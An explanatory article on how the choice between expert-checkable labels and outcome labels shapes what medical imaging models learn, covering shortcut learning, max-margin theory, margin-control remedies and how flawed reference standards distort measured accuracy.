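# Training AI on Outcomes the Input Does Not Show and on Judgments Experts Can Check

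## Labels an expert can check and labels the input does not show

Many medical AI systems learn from examples. Developers collect thousands of inputs, such as X-rays, give each one a label, which is the answer they want from the model, and adjust the model until its answers come close to the labels. For a chest X-ray of a patient who came to a hospital in 2020 with a fever and a cough, the label could record that a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) sees signs of COVID-19 in the image. It could also record that the patient's laboratory test for the virus was positive.

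A patient's test result and a radiologist's reading of the X-ray often agree, but a person can carry the virus with clear lungs, and a radiologist can mistake another infection for COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) labeled one collection of Spanish X-rays in two ways. It first counted an image as positive if the patient had tested positive, and then only if a radiologist had also noted evidence of the disease.

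The radiologist's verdict is an expert-checkable label because a competent person can confirm or reject it by inspecting the input alone. The laboratory result is an outcome label because it does not come from inspecting the input. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives a quick test for telling them apart. Editing the image on a computer could change the radiologist's verdict but not the laboratory result.

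The choice of label affects which cues a model learns and how well people can check the model afterwards. A model trained on labels that experts can check also learns the experts' mistakes. A model trained on outcomes can learn things that experts miss, but training then rewards any cue that happens to predict the outcome, and experts may be unable to tell whether a particular answer is right. Developers of language models face a similar choice between rewarding answers that people judge to be good and rewarding answers that a later test confirms.

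### Terms from diagnostic testing

Most of medicine's vocabulary for judging tests also applies to trained models. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of test accuracy, defines the target condition as the disease or condition that a test should detect, and the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has it. In the COVID-19 example, the target condition could be infection with the virus, and the reference standard is then usually RT-PCR, a laboratory test on samples from the nose and throat. RT-PCR makes mistakes too, as Cochrane's *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?* points out, and doctors sometimes need a second test to confirm a diagnosis. A "positive" label therefore means that the reference standard came back positive, and usually, but not always, that the patient was infected.

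Which patients count as positive depends on the target condition. *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays* evaluated a computer-aided detection system on 172 patients using two reference standards. Eighty patients tested positive for infection by RT-PCR. Computed tomography (CT), which shows the lungs in far more detail than an X-ray, found pneumonia in 67 patients, all among those 80. A model that flagged the other 13 would be correct if the target condition were infection but incorrect if it were pneumonia. QUADAS-3, a February 2026 tool for assessing accuracy studies, includes the target condition as one of the four domains in which reviewers look for bias, according to the University of Bristol.

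Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. Cochrane pooled 17 studies of chest X-rays in people with suspected COVID-19 and found a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 73.3%. If 100 out of 1,000 people have the disease, X-rays with that accuracy would flag about 73 of them and about 240 of the 900 who do not have it, so fewer than one in four flagged people would be a true case. Sensitivity ranged from 44% to 94% across the individual studies, and Bossuyt and colleagues stress that both sensitivity and specificity depend on which patients take the test and how researchers define the reference standard.

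Most models give a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often summarise the scores with the AUC, the probability that a random case scores higher than a random non-case. With an AUC of 0.8, an infected patient's X-ray scores higher than an uninfected patient's in 80 of every 100 pairs. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

None of these figures depends on how the model reaches its answers. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. It also describes a pneumonia model that did well on scans from the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a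 metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. A stable feature keeps its relation to the label across places and times, and fluid in the lungs is more likely to do so than a metal token. Models can also learn shortcuts when experts can check the labels. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists models that detected a collapsed lung from the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it.

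### Recognised, overlooked and absent information

The information relevant to an outcome falls into three parts. Experts recognise some of what is in the input, such as hazy patches in both lungs on a chest X-ray. They overlook other information in the input, perhaps because the pattern is faint or because nobody taught them to look for it. The rest is not in the input. For example, a virus that has infected the throat but not yet the lungs may leave no trace on the X-ray.

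Expert-checkable labels contain only what experts recognise in the input, plus their errors. An outcome label also depends on information that experts overlook and information that the input does not contain. The overlooked information is the reason to train on outcomes, since a model that learns to use it could outperform the experts. The absent information causes problems because the model cannot read it from the image, yet training still rewards a good guess, and a cue such as the hospital, the machine or the patient's apparent age may make that guess better than chance.

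Counts of normal X-rays in two studies give very different estimates of how often a COVID-19 infection doesn't show on a chest X-ray. In *Chest x-ray findings and temporal lung changes in patients with COVID-19 pneumonia*, 75 of 88 patients with a positive RT-PCR (85%) had no abnormality on any chest X-ray, and about half of those 75 had symptoms. In *Chest X-ray findings monitoring COVID-19 disease course and severity*, 130 of 350 infected patients had a normal first X-ray, but 48 of them developed abnormalities later, so only 82 (23%) never showed any. The difference probably has a lot to do with which patients each hospital X-rayed and when.

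A deeper problem with such counts is that "normal" means only that a reader reported nothing, which happens both when the information is absent and when the reader overlooks it. A normal reading therefore does not establish that the information is absent. Checking against a better instrument helps a little. For the 13 infected patients whose CT showed no pneumonia, it is reasonable to think that an X-ray had no pneumonia to show. But when CT shows pneumonia and the X-ray looks clear, we still don't know whether the X-ray contains signs that the reader missed.

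Medical images do seem to contain information that radiology reports leave out. *Glyph* (2026) describes a method that breaks down what a model has learned from medical images into separate concepts, then tries to interpret each one automatically from the matching reports. This interpretation worked for 52.5% of the image concepts. Radiologists who looked at the images could identify a meaning for many of the others. One concept that the reports could not explain was closely associated with laboratory measures of inflammation, cholesterol and albumin, though this association does not show whether the concept would hold up at another hospital.

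The hardest case is predicting something that experts cannot find. Some patients report more knee pain than a radiologist's grade of their X-ray would suggest, and this is more common in disadvantaged groups. One explanation, recounted by Stanford HAI, is that factors outside the knee, such as stress, make the pain worse. A team from Stanford, Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley trained a model to predict patients' own pain scores from the X-rays, and its severity measure accounted for nearly five times as much of the racial gap in pain as the standard grade did. According to slides on the work at the National Academies, pain must be in the knee if it can be predicted from an image of the knee.

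That inference is too quick. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* recounts how Hill and colleagues trained a model that predicted from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid eating refried beans. Knee anatomy is not a plausible source of that information. The most likely explanation is that X-rays contain traces of who the patient is and where the image was taken, and that diet varies with both. Pain also varies with both. The knee model may still have found real damage that the standard grade misses, which is far more plausible than finding a dietary preference in the knee, but predictive success alone cannot establish this. Disputes over outcome labels are repeatedly about whether a model has detected overlooked information in the input or is using a correlated cue to predict something the input does not show.

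### Where outcome labels come from

The simplest source of a label that the input does not show is often another instrument, as when a CT scan supplies the label for an X-ray. A tissue sample is usually more authoritative. A doctor looking at a photograph of a mole might label it "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant", whereas a biopsy lets a pathologist examine the cells. But doctors order biopsies only for moles that already look suspicious, so, as Castro and colleagues note, a collection of biopsied moles does not represent moles in general.

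Other labels, such as pain ratings, come from the patient. No instrument can show that a patient's report of pain is wrong, so the report is the best reference standard available. The lack of an outside check also leaves the report open to everything else that affects how people feel and answer questionnaires.

Other labels record later events, such as a fracture, a relapse or a death. *Beyond Algorithms* (2026) argues that imaging models often reproduce a diagnosis the clinic could already get by other means, and that predicting the course of a disease would do more to inform treatment. Such predictions may well be more useful for treatment, but a later event also depends on what happens after the image is taken, including the treatment, so much of the information that determines it cannot be in the image.

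### Labels from written reports

Large collections of medical images seldom come with purpose-made labels, so developers extract labels from the reports that radiologists wrote in the course of their work. An expert may be unable to check these labels from the image alone, because the radiologist may also have known the patient's history, blood tests or earlier scans.

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared labels from images with labels from reports for 500 chest X-ray studies. Five radiologists labelled each study from the images alone, with the majority deciding, and another radiologist labelled it from the summary section of the original report. The two sets of labels agreed poorly, with an average Cohen's kappa between 0.31 and 0.43, depending on how the researchers treated uncertain wording (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In 49 studies, the report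 mentioned edema (fluid in the lungs) but the image readers found none. One of these reports contained the phrase "decreased pulmonary edema", a comparison the writer could make only after seeing an earlier image.

Some of the disagreement has causes other than extra knowledge. The two groups followed different labelling rules, and in intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists do not consistently report an enlarged heart unless it has changed in a clinically important way. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), an earlier comparison of 1,000 chest X-ray studies, shows errors in both directions. In that comparison, 239 reports were counted as normal where the image readers disagreed, and 194 were counted as abnormal where image review found nothing.

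Models trained on radiology reports learn to refer to information they were not given. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) show models describing a finding as "new from prior exam" when they had received no prior exam. Supplying the earlier studies and the reason for the scan reduced such inventions. What is missing depends on what developers choose to include in the input, and here they could add some of the missing information.

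Other parts of a report have nothing to do with the patient. George, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective in Cone Beam CT*, studied reports on 622 three-dimensional scans of the jaw from four centres. The centre alone predicted which stock sentences a report contained with an average AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.663 for their model based on the images. Much of the label was clearly the centre's house style, though a stronger image model might close that gap.

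House style also distorts how finished models score. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, rewrote reference reports in other styles, and radiologists judged that 98.8% of the rewrites kept the clinical interpretation. Condensing the normal findings was enough to move one model from third to first on a common metric.

### Checking one case and checking many

Overseeability is how well people can tell, while there is still time to act, whether a model's outputs are right. They can check a single case by looking at the input and judging the answer, or track results over many cases and count the errors.

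An expert can check a claim about a single case from the image only when the image shows whether the claim is true. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for unsupported statements in AI-written reports. Its definition covers statements that a reader can assess visually, such as "no focal consolidation" (no solid-looking patch in the lung). It excludes statements that the image alone cannot confirm or refute, such as a prediction that the patient's RT-PCR will be positive.

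Tracking results can show whether such predictions are accurate, provided that the results arrive. RT-PCR takes at least a day, so a hospital could compare an X-ray model's predictions with laboratory results every week. If the model predicts fractures ten years ahead, the results come too late to help the patients being tracked. Often there is no result to compare with, because, as Castro and colleagues observe, images in everyday use do not come with a confirmed answer, which makes a model's performance hard or impossible to assess.

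The precision of a sensitivity estimate also depends on the number of confirmed cases. With 100 cases, a hospital can estimate a sensitivity of 73% to within about 9 percentage points either way; with 1,000 cases, the margin is about 3 points. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the hospital could know the X-ray's accuracy exactly and still not know which of the 313 flagged patients were the 73 true cases.

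A radiologist looking at a chest X-ray can usually catch a model that has missed an obvious sign. Checking the model is much harder when it flags an image that looks clear. The model may have found something that radiologists overlook, or it may be responding to the style of lettering in the corner, and the radiologist can't tell which by looking at the lungs.

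## What each kind of label rewards a model for learning

What training rewards partly determines whether a model relies on the lungs or on the lettering in the corner. Most classifiers learn by minimising the log-loss, also called cross-entropy. For each training example, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients with identical images have the disease. The model must give all 100 the same probability q, so its average penalty is −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = 0.3. The same reasoning applies to any other share. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, training therefore leads to the ideal predictor, which gives the probability of the label given the whole input, written P(Y | X).

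The whole input includes the lettering, the scanner's noise pattern and the patient's apparent age. The ideal predictor uses such a cue only if it adds information about the label beyond what the rest of the input provides.

If radiologists call an image positive whenever it shows a hazy patch and negative otherwise, the patch determines the label at every hospital, so also knowing the hospital doesn't improve the prediction. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, call such problems perception tasks and point out that the best predictor for them stays the best when the relation between the label and a shortcut, such as the hospital, changes. When the label is an outcome, such as infection, the visible finding often predicts it only partly. Some people with a clear X-ray are infected, and any cue that helps identify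 them lowers the loss.

### Two hospitals and a third

Suppose a finding appears in 60% of people who have a disease and in 5% of people who do not. Half of the patients at hospital A and a tenth of those at hospital B have the disease. Of 1,000 patients at A, 500 have the disease, and 200 of these lack the finding. Of the 500 healthy patients, 475 lack it too. A patient at A without the finding therefore has a 200 in 675 chance of having the disease, or 30%. At B, the same calculation gives a chance of 40 in 895, or 4%.

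| Probability of disease | With the finding | Without the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (prevalence 50%) | 92% | 30% |
| Hospital B (prevalence 10%) | 57% | 4% |
| Equal mix of A and B, hospital unknown | 84% | 15% |

A model trained on the outcome does better if it can identify the hospital from the image. With equal numbers of patients from A and B, knowing the hospital lowers the average log-loss from 0.43 to 0.37 and raises the AUC from 0.78 to 0.87. Within either hospital the AUC stays at 0.78, because the whole gain comes from ranking A's patients above B's.

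If the label is instead the radiologist's verdict on whether the finding is present, the hospital still correlates with it, since 32.5% of A's images and 10.5% of B's are positive. But once the model has determined from the image whether the finding is present, the hospital adds no information, so the ideal predictor of the radiologist's verdict does not use it.

The two models differ when they are used at hospital C. Suppose C has B's prevalence of 10% but A's make of scanner, and the outcome model has learned to recognise the scanner. The model then gives C's patients the probabilities it learned at A. Among 1,000 patients, it predicts about 362 cases when there are only 100, and doctors who follow up every patient with a predicted risk above 25% will follow up all 1,000. If C instead has A's prevalence and B's scanner, the model underestimates the risk. It gives a 4% risk to the 675 patients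 without the finding, 200 of whom have the disease.

The model trained on the expert's label still detects the finding at C as it did at A and B, but it misses 40% of the diseased patients at every hospital. Doctors also have to work out how likely disease is at their own hospital, given the presence or absence of the finding. The finding multiplies the odds of disease by 12 (60% divided by 5%), and its absence multiplies them by 0.42. At a hospital with a prevalence of 20%, the odds start at 1 to 4, so the finding raises the probability to 75% and its absence lowers it to about 10%.

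Developers who know the new prevalence can build the same correction into an outcome model. Castro and colleagues describe doing this by applying Bayes' rule with the new prevalence or by reweighting the training examples to match it. Both methods assume that diseased patients' images look the same in the new place as in the old, and likewise for healthy patients. The assumption fails for a model that relies on the marks scanners leave in images, because how often each scanner's marks appear has changed.

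In medicine nobody can be sure which information the outcome depends on, but in one case from computer science this is known. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a problem, using labels from running both. The two algorithms only compare values to see which is smaller, so stretching the scale of the values without changing their order cannot affect which algorithm wins. But it does change some of the features that describe the problem to the model.

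On ordinary test problems, the model explained 85% of the variation in the outcome (an R² of 0.85). On stretched versions of the same problems, its R² fell to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter had an R² of 0.45 on both. Information with no influence on the outcome had therefore greatly improved the ordinary score, probably because it helped identify which of the benchmark's standard functions a problem came from, much as a scanner's marks identify a hospital. When Tanaka and colleagues removed this information from the input by computing the features from the order of the values alone, R² stayed at 0.66, which was higher than either of the other models achieved on the stretched problems.

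### Which way the cause runs

The image-editing test that Castro and colleagues propose also shows the direction of causation. If editing the image could change the label, the image causes the label, and they call the prediction task causal. If the label, or the condition it stands for, causes the image's appearance, they call the task anticausal. In their example of moles, predicting the doctor's visual judgment is causal, while predicting the biopsy result is anticausal because skin cancer affects how a mole looks.

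In their other main example, a team of radiologists outlines brain tumours by hand on MRI scans. Changing the pixels could change the outline, but redrawing the outline would not change the scan. The task is therefore causal, even if the radiologists also knew the diagnosis. A model trained on these outlines learns to draw them as that team does, and the results may not match the tumour's true extent.

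Some labels fit neither description. A scan and a fracture five years later both depend on the state of the bone. The fracture did not cause the scan, and editing the scan file would not prevent the fracture. According to Castro and colleagues, researchers often treat such cases like anticausal ones.

Causal direction helps predict what will change when a model moves to a new setting. In a causal task, a different mix of patients doesn't change how images are labelled, so the model still works if it was flexible enough and its training data covered the new kinds of patient. Annotators who follow different rules do change how images are labelled, and the only general fix may be to relabel them. In an anticausal task, the prevalence of the disease can change, as at hospital C, or the disease can present differently in the new population. A new scanner can cause problems in either kind of task.

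Knowing whether a task is causal or anticausal is not enough to tell whether a shortcut lowers the loss. If the finding appeared in every diseased person and in no healthy one, predicting a biopsy result would still be anticausal, but knowing the hospital would not improve the prediction. If radiologists at hospital A call faint patches positive and those at hospital B do not, knowing the hospital helps to predict the label, even though the label passes the editing test. When the chance of including a case in a dataset depends on both the image and the label, as it may in a curated benchmark, the dataset can also show a correlation that the population lacks.

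The important condition is that nothing besides the stable feature helps to predict the label. Labels that experts can check usually come closer to meeting it, because an expert who sees only the image must base the label on the image. Labeling mistakes that vary with the hospital or scanner would still violate this condition.

### A shortcut that the ideal predictor ignores

With limited data, many models can fit every training example, and the ideal predictor is only one of them. Which one training produces depends on the algorithm. Puli and colleagues prove that ordinary training can favour a shortcut even when a stable feature fully determines the label.

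Their examples have a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A shortcut z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. The input is a list of d numbers:

x = [B·z, y, δ]

The first number is the shortcut multiplied by a constant B greater than 1. The second is the stable feature, which here is the label itself. The remaining d − 2 numbers, written as δ, are random noise. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It could classify every example correctly, in training and anywhere else, by putting all its weight on the second number.

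In the simulation, Puli and colleagues set d = 300 and B = 10. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut was right 90% of the time and tested it on 1,000 in which the shortcut was right 10% of the time. The model classified all the training examples correctly, with a loss of around one billionth, but its test accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and on about 30% of the rest. Its test accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

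This happens because log-loss keeps falling as margins grow. An example's margin is the model's score multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the model is right and larger when the model is more confident. When a linear model can separate the two classes, gradient descent on this loss approaches the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

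A model that relies on the stable feature alone needs a weight of 1, for a sum of squares of 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 gives the same margin wherever the shortcut is right, for a sum of squares of 0.01. The model can use the noise to fit the examples where the shortcut is wrong, which Puli and colleagues call the leftover group. In many dimensions, one example's noise is nearly unrelated to another's, so weights that match the leftover examples' noise raise their margins and barely change the others. For ten leftover examples in 1,000 dimensions, a rough calculation gives a sum of squares of around 0.2 for the shortcut and noise together, compared with 1 for the stable feature.

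Theorem 1 makes this precise. Let w₁ and w₂ be the max-margin weights on the shortcut and the stable feature, n the number of training examples and k the number in the leftover group. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, whenever

n > N₀, 0 < k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n) and B > C₂·√(d/k),

the inequality B·w₁ > w₂ holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). In words, if the exceptions are few, the noise has enough dimensions for each exception and the shortcut is large enough, the trained model depends more on the shortcut than on the feature that determines the label. On a new leftover example the two features together then push the score the wrong way, and fresh noise is as likely to help as to hurt, so the model is right at most half the time.

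Many researchers had attributed shortcuts to models having more parameters than training examples. Puli and colleagues show that the result also holds with fewer parameters than examples, as in their simulation. In that case, however, the condition on d requires the share of exceptions to stay below a bound that shrinks like 1/log n. The theorem therefore does not cover a fixed share of exceptions, such as 10%, as these datasets grow. The simulation had about 100 exceptions in 300 dimensions and would meet the condition only if C₁ were below about 0.4. If C₁ is larger, the simulation shows the effect occurring where the theorem does not apply.

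### Equal margins as a remedy

The max-margin solution lets some margins be much larger than others. In the simulation, the examples that the shortcut gets right have larger margins than the leftover group. Puli and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if every training example must have exactly the same margin b, and there are fewer dimensions than examples, the only linear model that qualifies puts a weight of b on the stable feature and zero on everything else. The requirement gives one equation per example. These weights satisfy every equation, and because the noise is random, no other weights do.

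Puli and colleagues turned this into four training losses, which they call margin control, that penalise margins that grow too large. One adds a penalty proportional to the square of the model's score. They tested the losses on three standard datasets with known shortcuts: Waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird; CelebA, where gender predicts hair colour; and CivilComments, where mentions of demographic groups predict whether a comment is toxic. They measured accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where the model did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

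| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Margin control, range of four losses |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

Each figure averages only two runs, but every loss improved on ordinary training on every dataset. The gains persisted when the researchers chose the settings without any information about the shortcuts. On CelebA, ordinary training then reached 57.5%, and margin control reached between 70.3% and 76.7%. Even with that information, the best loss for each dataset got between 17% and 30% of the worst group wrong, so either unequal margins explain only part of the problem in real images and text, or these losses only partly correct the margins.

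The remedy is also better suited to labels that the input determines, because equal margins mean equal confidence in every case. In the hospital example, the correct probabilities range from 4% to 92%, so a model that was equally confident about every patient would give most of them the wrong probability.

### Predictivity and availability

The constant B makes the shortcut easier for training to pick up without changing how well the shortcut predicts the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

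Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets with a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more predictive. They then amplified the shortcut to make it more available. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat, so they measured shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's. With enough amplification, networks preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

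In images, a feature can become more available by covering more pixels. Hermann and colleagues generated pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when it was the less reliable one. They also trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" surroundings fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took out the background's colour. If the same holds for X-rays, a network may favour a scanner's noise pattern over a hairline fracture because the noise covers the whole image.

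One result seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had little or no shortcut bias, and proved in a simplified setting that linear networks are unbiased while networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity are not. The datasets probably account for the difference. The max-margin argument requires that a linear model can fit every example and that the data have spare noise dimensions in which to memorise the exceptions. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the classes overlap, so no linear model can fit every example, and there are no spare noise dimensions.

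For ReLU networks, their analysis shows that the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and separation between the classes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar product in a different way. It shows that a network learns the shortcut faster early in training when βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ, where βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the shortcut and core features and α reflects how often the shortcut agrees with the label. The shortcut must therefore be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature if it agrees with the label 90% of the time, and more than five times as strong if it agrees 60% of the time. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also links reliance on a shortcut to the shortcut's simplicity, its correlation with the core feature, and the strength of regularisation,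 the penalty on large weights.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, connect availability directly to the max-margin solution. They show that the max-margin objective penalizes using a direction less when the data vary more along it, which is why a large B favors the shortcut. Whitening, a standard transformation that rescales the data to vary equally in all directions and removes correlations, eliminates this advantage. It also moves the solution towards equal margins, because the max-margin problem on whitened data is equivalent to minimizing the sum of squared margins while keeping every margin at 1 or above. In simulations on data much like Puli and colleagues', whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples.

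Under their formula for the whitened solution, which applies when the noise dimensions outnumber the examples, the model still relies on the shortcut to a degree that depends on how noisy the core feature is. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, its influence is zero when the core feature has no noise, about 2% of the core feature's at a noise level of 0.1, and 59% at a noise level of 1. Least-squares regression would choose exactly these proportions with unlimited data. Whitening removes the advantage of availability, but the incentive from the hospital example remains, since the shortcut adds information when the core feature doesn't fully determine the label.

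### Testing the account against newer theory

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, challenge the idea that maximising margins is the main cause of shortcut bias. They studied linear networks on clustered data, with most examples in clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label. As they strengthened a margin penalty on the squared score, the decision boundary approached the one that training on squared error would give, and that boundary still favours the shortcut. They conclude that controlling margins cannot remove the bias completely.

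Their result depends on variation within the clusters. In their experiments, changing the number of examples in each cluster had no effect on the boundary when the clusters were very tight. Puli and colleagues' stable feature has no variation, which is why equal margins work perfectly there. The two results are compatible, and together they limit the remedy to labels the model can read cleanly from the input. A radiologist's verdict on an obvious fracture may be close to such a label, but a verdict on a faint shadow is further from it, even though it is just as checkable.

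In the linear example, the model can rely on the shortcut because it memorises the exceptions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows that a model can also rely on a shortcut when it never sees the same example twice. The paper studies a two-layer network trained on small batches of fresh examples. Each input consists of numbers that are each +1 or −1, and the label is positive exactly when the first two differ. Neither of these two numbers predicts the label on its own, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number is a shortcut that disagrees with the label in a small share λ of cases.

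The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples confidently, they contribute little to further updates, so it hardly learns the true rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and to zero on the exceptions. This happens even with about enough data to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires exceptions to become rarer as the problem grows, as does Theorem 1 without extra parameters.

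In the paper's simulations with a larger, constant share of exceptions, the network learns the true rule later and keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. In a simplified version of the dynamics, the true rule initially grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so growth by the same factor takes more than four times as long at 1%. The analysis does not cover the full network in this case.

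Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about training on small batches. They model each training example as a player that supports either the core feature or the shortcut. In this model, training on the full dataset at every step eventually leads all the players to support the shortcut, while training on small random batches leads them to support the core feature.

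The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since LaBonte and Muthukumar also find that small-batch training can eventually learn the true rule if there are enough exceptions. Where the papers conflict, LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof deserves more weight because it follows a standard training algorithm from a random start, whereas Li and colleagues assume that separate subnetworks for the core feature and the shortcut already exist. Their experiment on coloured digits offers limited support. Small batches raised test accuracy from 97.10% to 98.06%, but the test images had the same link between colour and label as the training images, so a model could score well on most of them by using colour.

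### What more data can fix

Expert-checkable labels remove one of two incentives to learn shortcuts. When the input determines the label, a shortcut can't make the ideal predictor more accurate, but it may still be the easiest way to fit the training data. Outcome labels usually create both incentives.

More data affects the two kinds of label differently. In Puli and colleagues' example, adding training examples without adding dimensions eventually produces more exceptions to the shortcut than the model can fit using noise, so it has to use the stable feature. For a checkable label, collecting cases where the likely shortcut is wrong, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain, therefore makes sense. Giving the existing exceptions more weight may not help, because reweighting leads to the same max-margin solution, as Puli and colleagues note.

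With the outcome label in the hospital example, adding a million more patients from A and B would only reinforce the model's estimates of 30% and 4%. To stop the model from relying on the hospital, the developers would have to change the mix of patients. They could drop diseased patients from A until its prevalence matched B's, so that the hospital no longer predicted the outcome, but this would discard about 444 of every 500 diseased patients from A. The model's probabilities would also be too low for A until someone corrected them for the true prevalence. The developers could make this change only for cues they already knew about.

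## When the reference standard makes mistakes

Changing the mix of patients does not correct wrong labels. Developers usually score a finished model against the same kind of label they trained it on, so when a label is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, pointed out that treating a physician's diagnosis as correct makes computer diagnosis look less accurate than it is.

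### Apparent accuracy

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease and that the reference standard is an expert with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The expert flags 160 of the patients with the disease and 40 of the 800 without it. A perfect model also flags 200 patients, all with the disease, but the expert flagged only 160 of them.

The perfect model has a sensitivity of 80% (160 of 200) and a specificity of 95% (760 of 800) when scored against the expert. The 40 diseased patients whom the expert missed count as the model's false alarms, and the 40 healthy patients whom the expert flagged count as its misses.

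The general formulas assume conditional independence, meaning that once a patient's true state is fixed, the model's errors are unrelated to the expert's. Let π be the prevalence, sₘ and cₘ the model's sensitivity and specificity, and sₑ and cₑ the expert's. Then:

apparent sensitivity = [π·sₘ·sₑ + (1 − π)(1 − cₘ)(1 − cₑ)] / [π·sₑ + (1 − π)(1 − cₑ)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − π)·cₘ·cₑ + π(1 − sₘ)(1 − sₑ)] / [(1 − π)·cₑ + π(1 − sₑ)]

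The first formula divides the share of patients whom both flag, diseased or healthy, by the share whom the expert flags. The second divides the share whom both clear by the share whom the expert clears.

For a perfect model, the apparent sensitivity is the share of the expert's positives who have the disease. It equals the expert's sensitivity here only because the number of people the expert flags happens to equal the number who are ill. At a prevalence of 5%, the same perfect model would appear to have a sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 99%. A model's score can therefore differ between two hospitals with different prevalence, even if the model's accuracy and the experts' accuracy are the same at both.

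### Correlated errors

A model that copies the expert's every verdict has the expert's true accuracy, 80% and 95%, but its apparent accuracy is 100% on both measures. The formulas above do not give this result because the copy's errors are not independent of the expert's. Correlated errors add the same amount to the top of both fractions:

K = π·k₁ + (1 − π)·k₀

k₁ is the covariance between the two verdicts among diseased patients, and k₀ is the covariance among healthy ones. For the copy, k₁ is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and k₀ is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so K is 0.07. Dividing K by the share of patients whom the expert flags (20%) gives the increase in apparent sensitivity, 35 percentage points. Dividing K by the share whom the expert clears (80%) gives the increase in apparent specificity, nearly 9 points.

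| Model | True sensitivity and specificity | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 80%, 95% |
| As accurate as the expert, independent errors | 80%, 95% | 65%, 91% |
| As accurate as the expert, errors correlated at 0.5 | 80%, 95% | 83%, 96% |
| Copy of the expert | 80%, 95% | 100%, 100% |

At a correlation of 3/7, or about 0.43, a model no better than the expert produces exactly the same table of agreements and disagreements as the perfect model, so the table alone cannot distinguish them. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) likewise warns that when a new test agrees poorly with an old one, statistics cannot determine which is better. The guidance therefore reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a proper reference standard and calls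 the figures from other comparisons "percent agreement".

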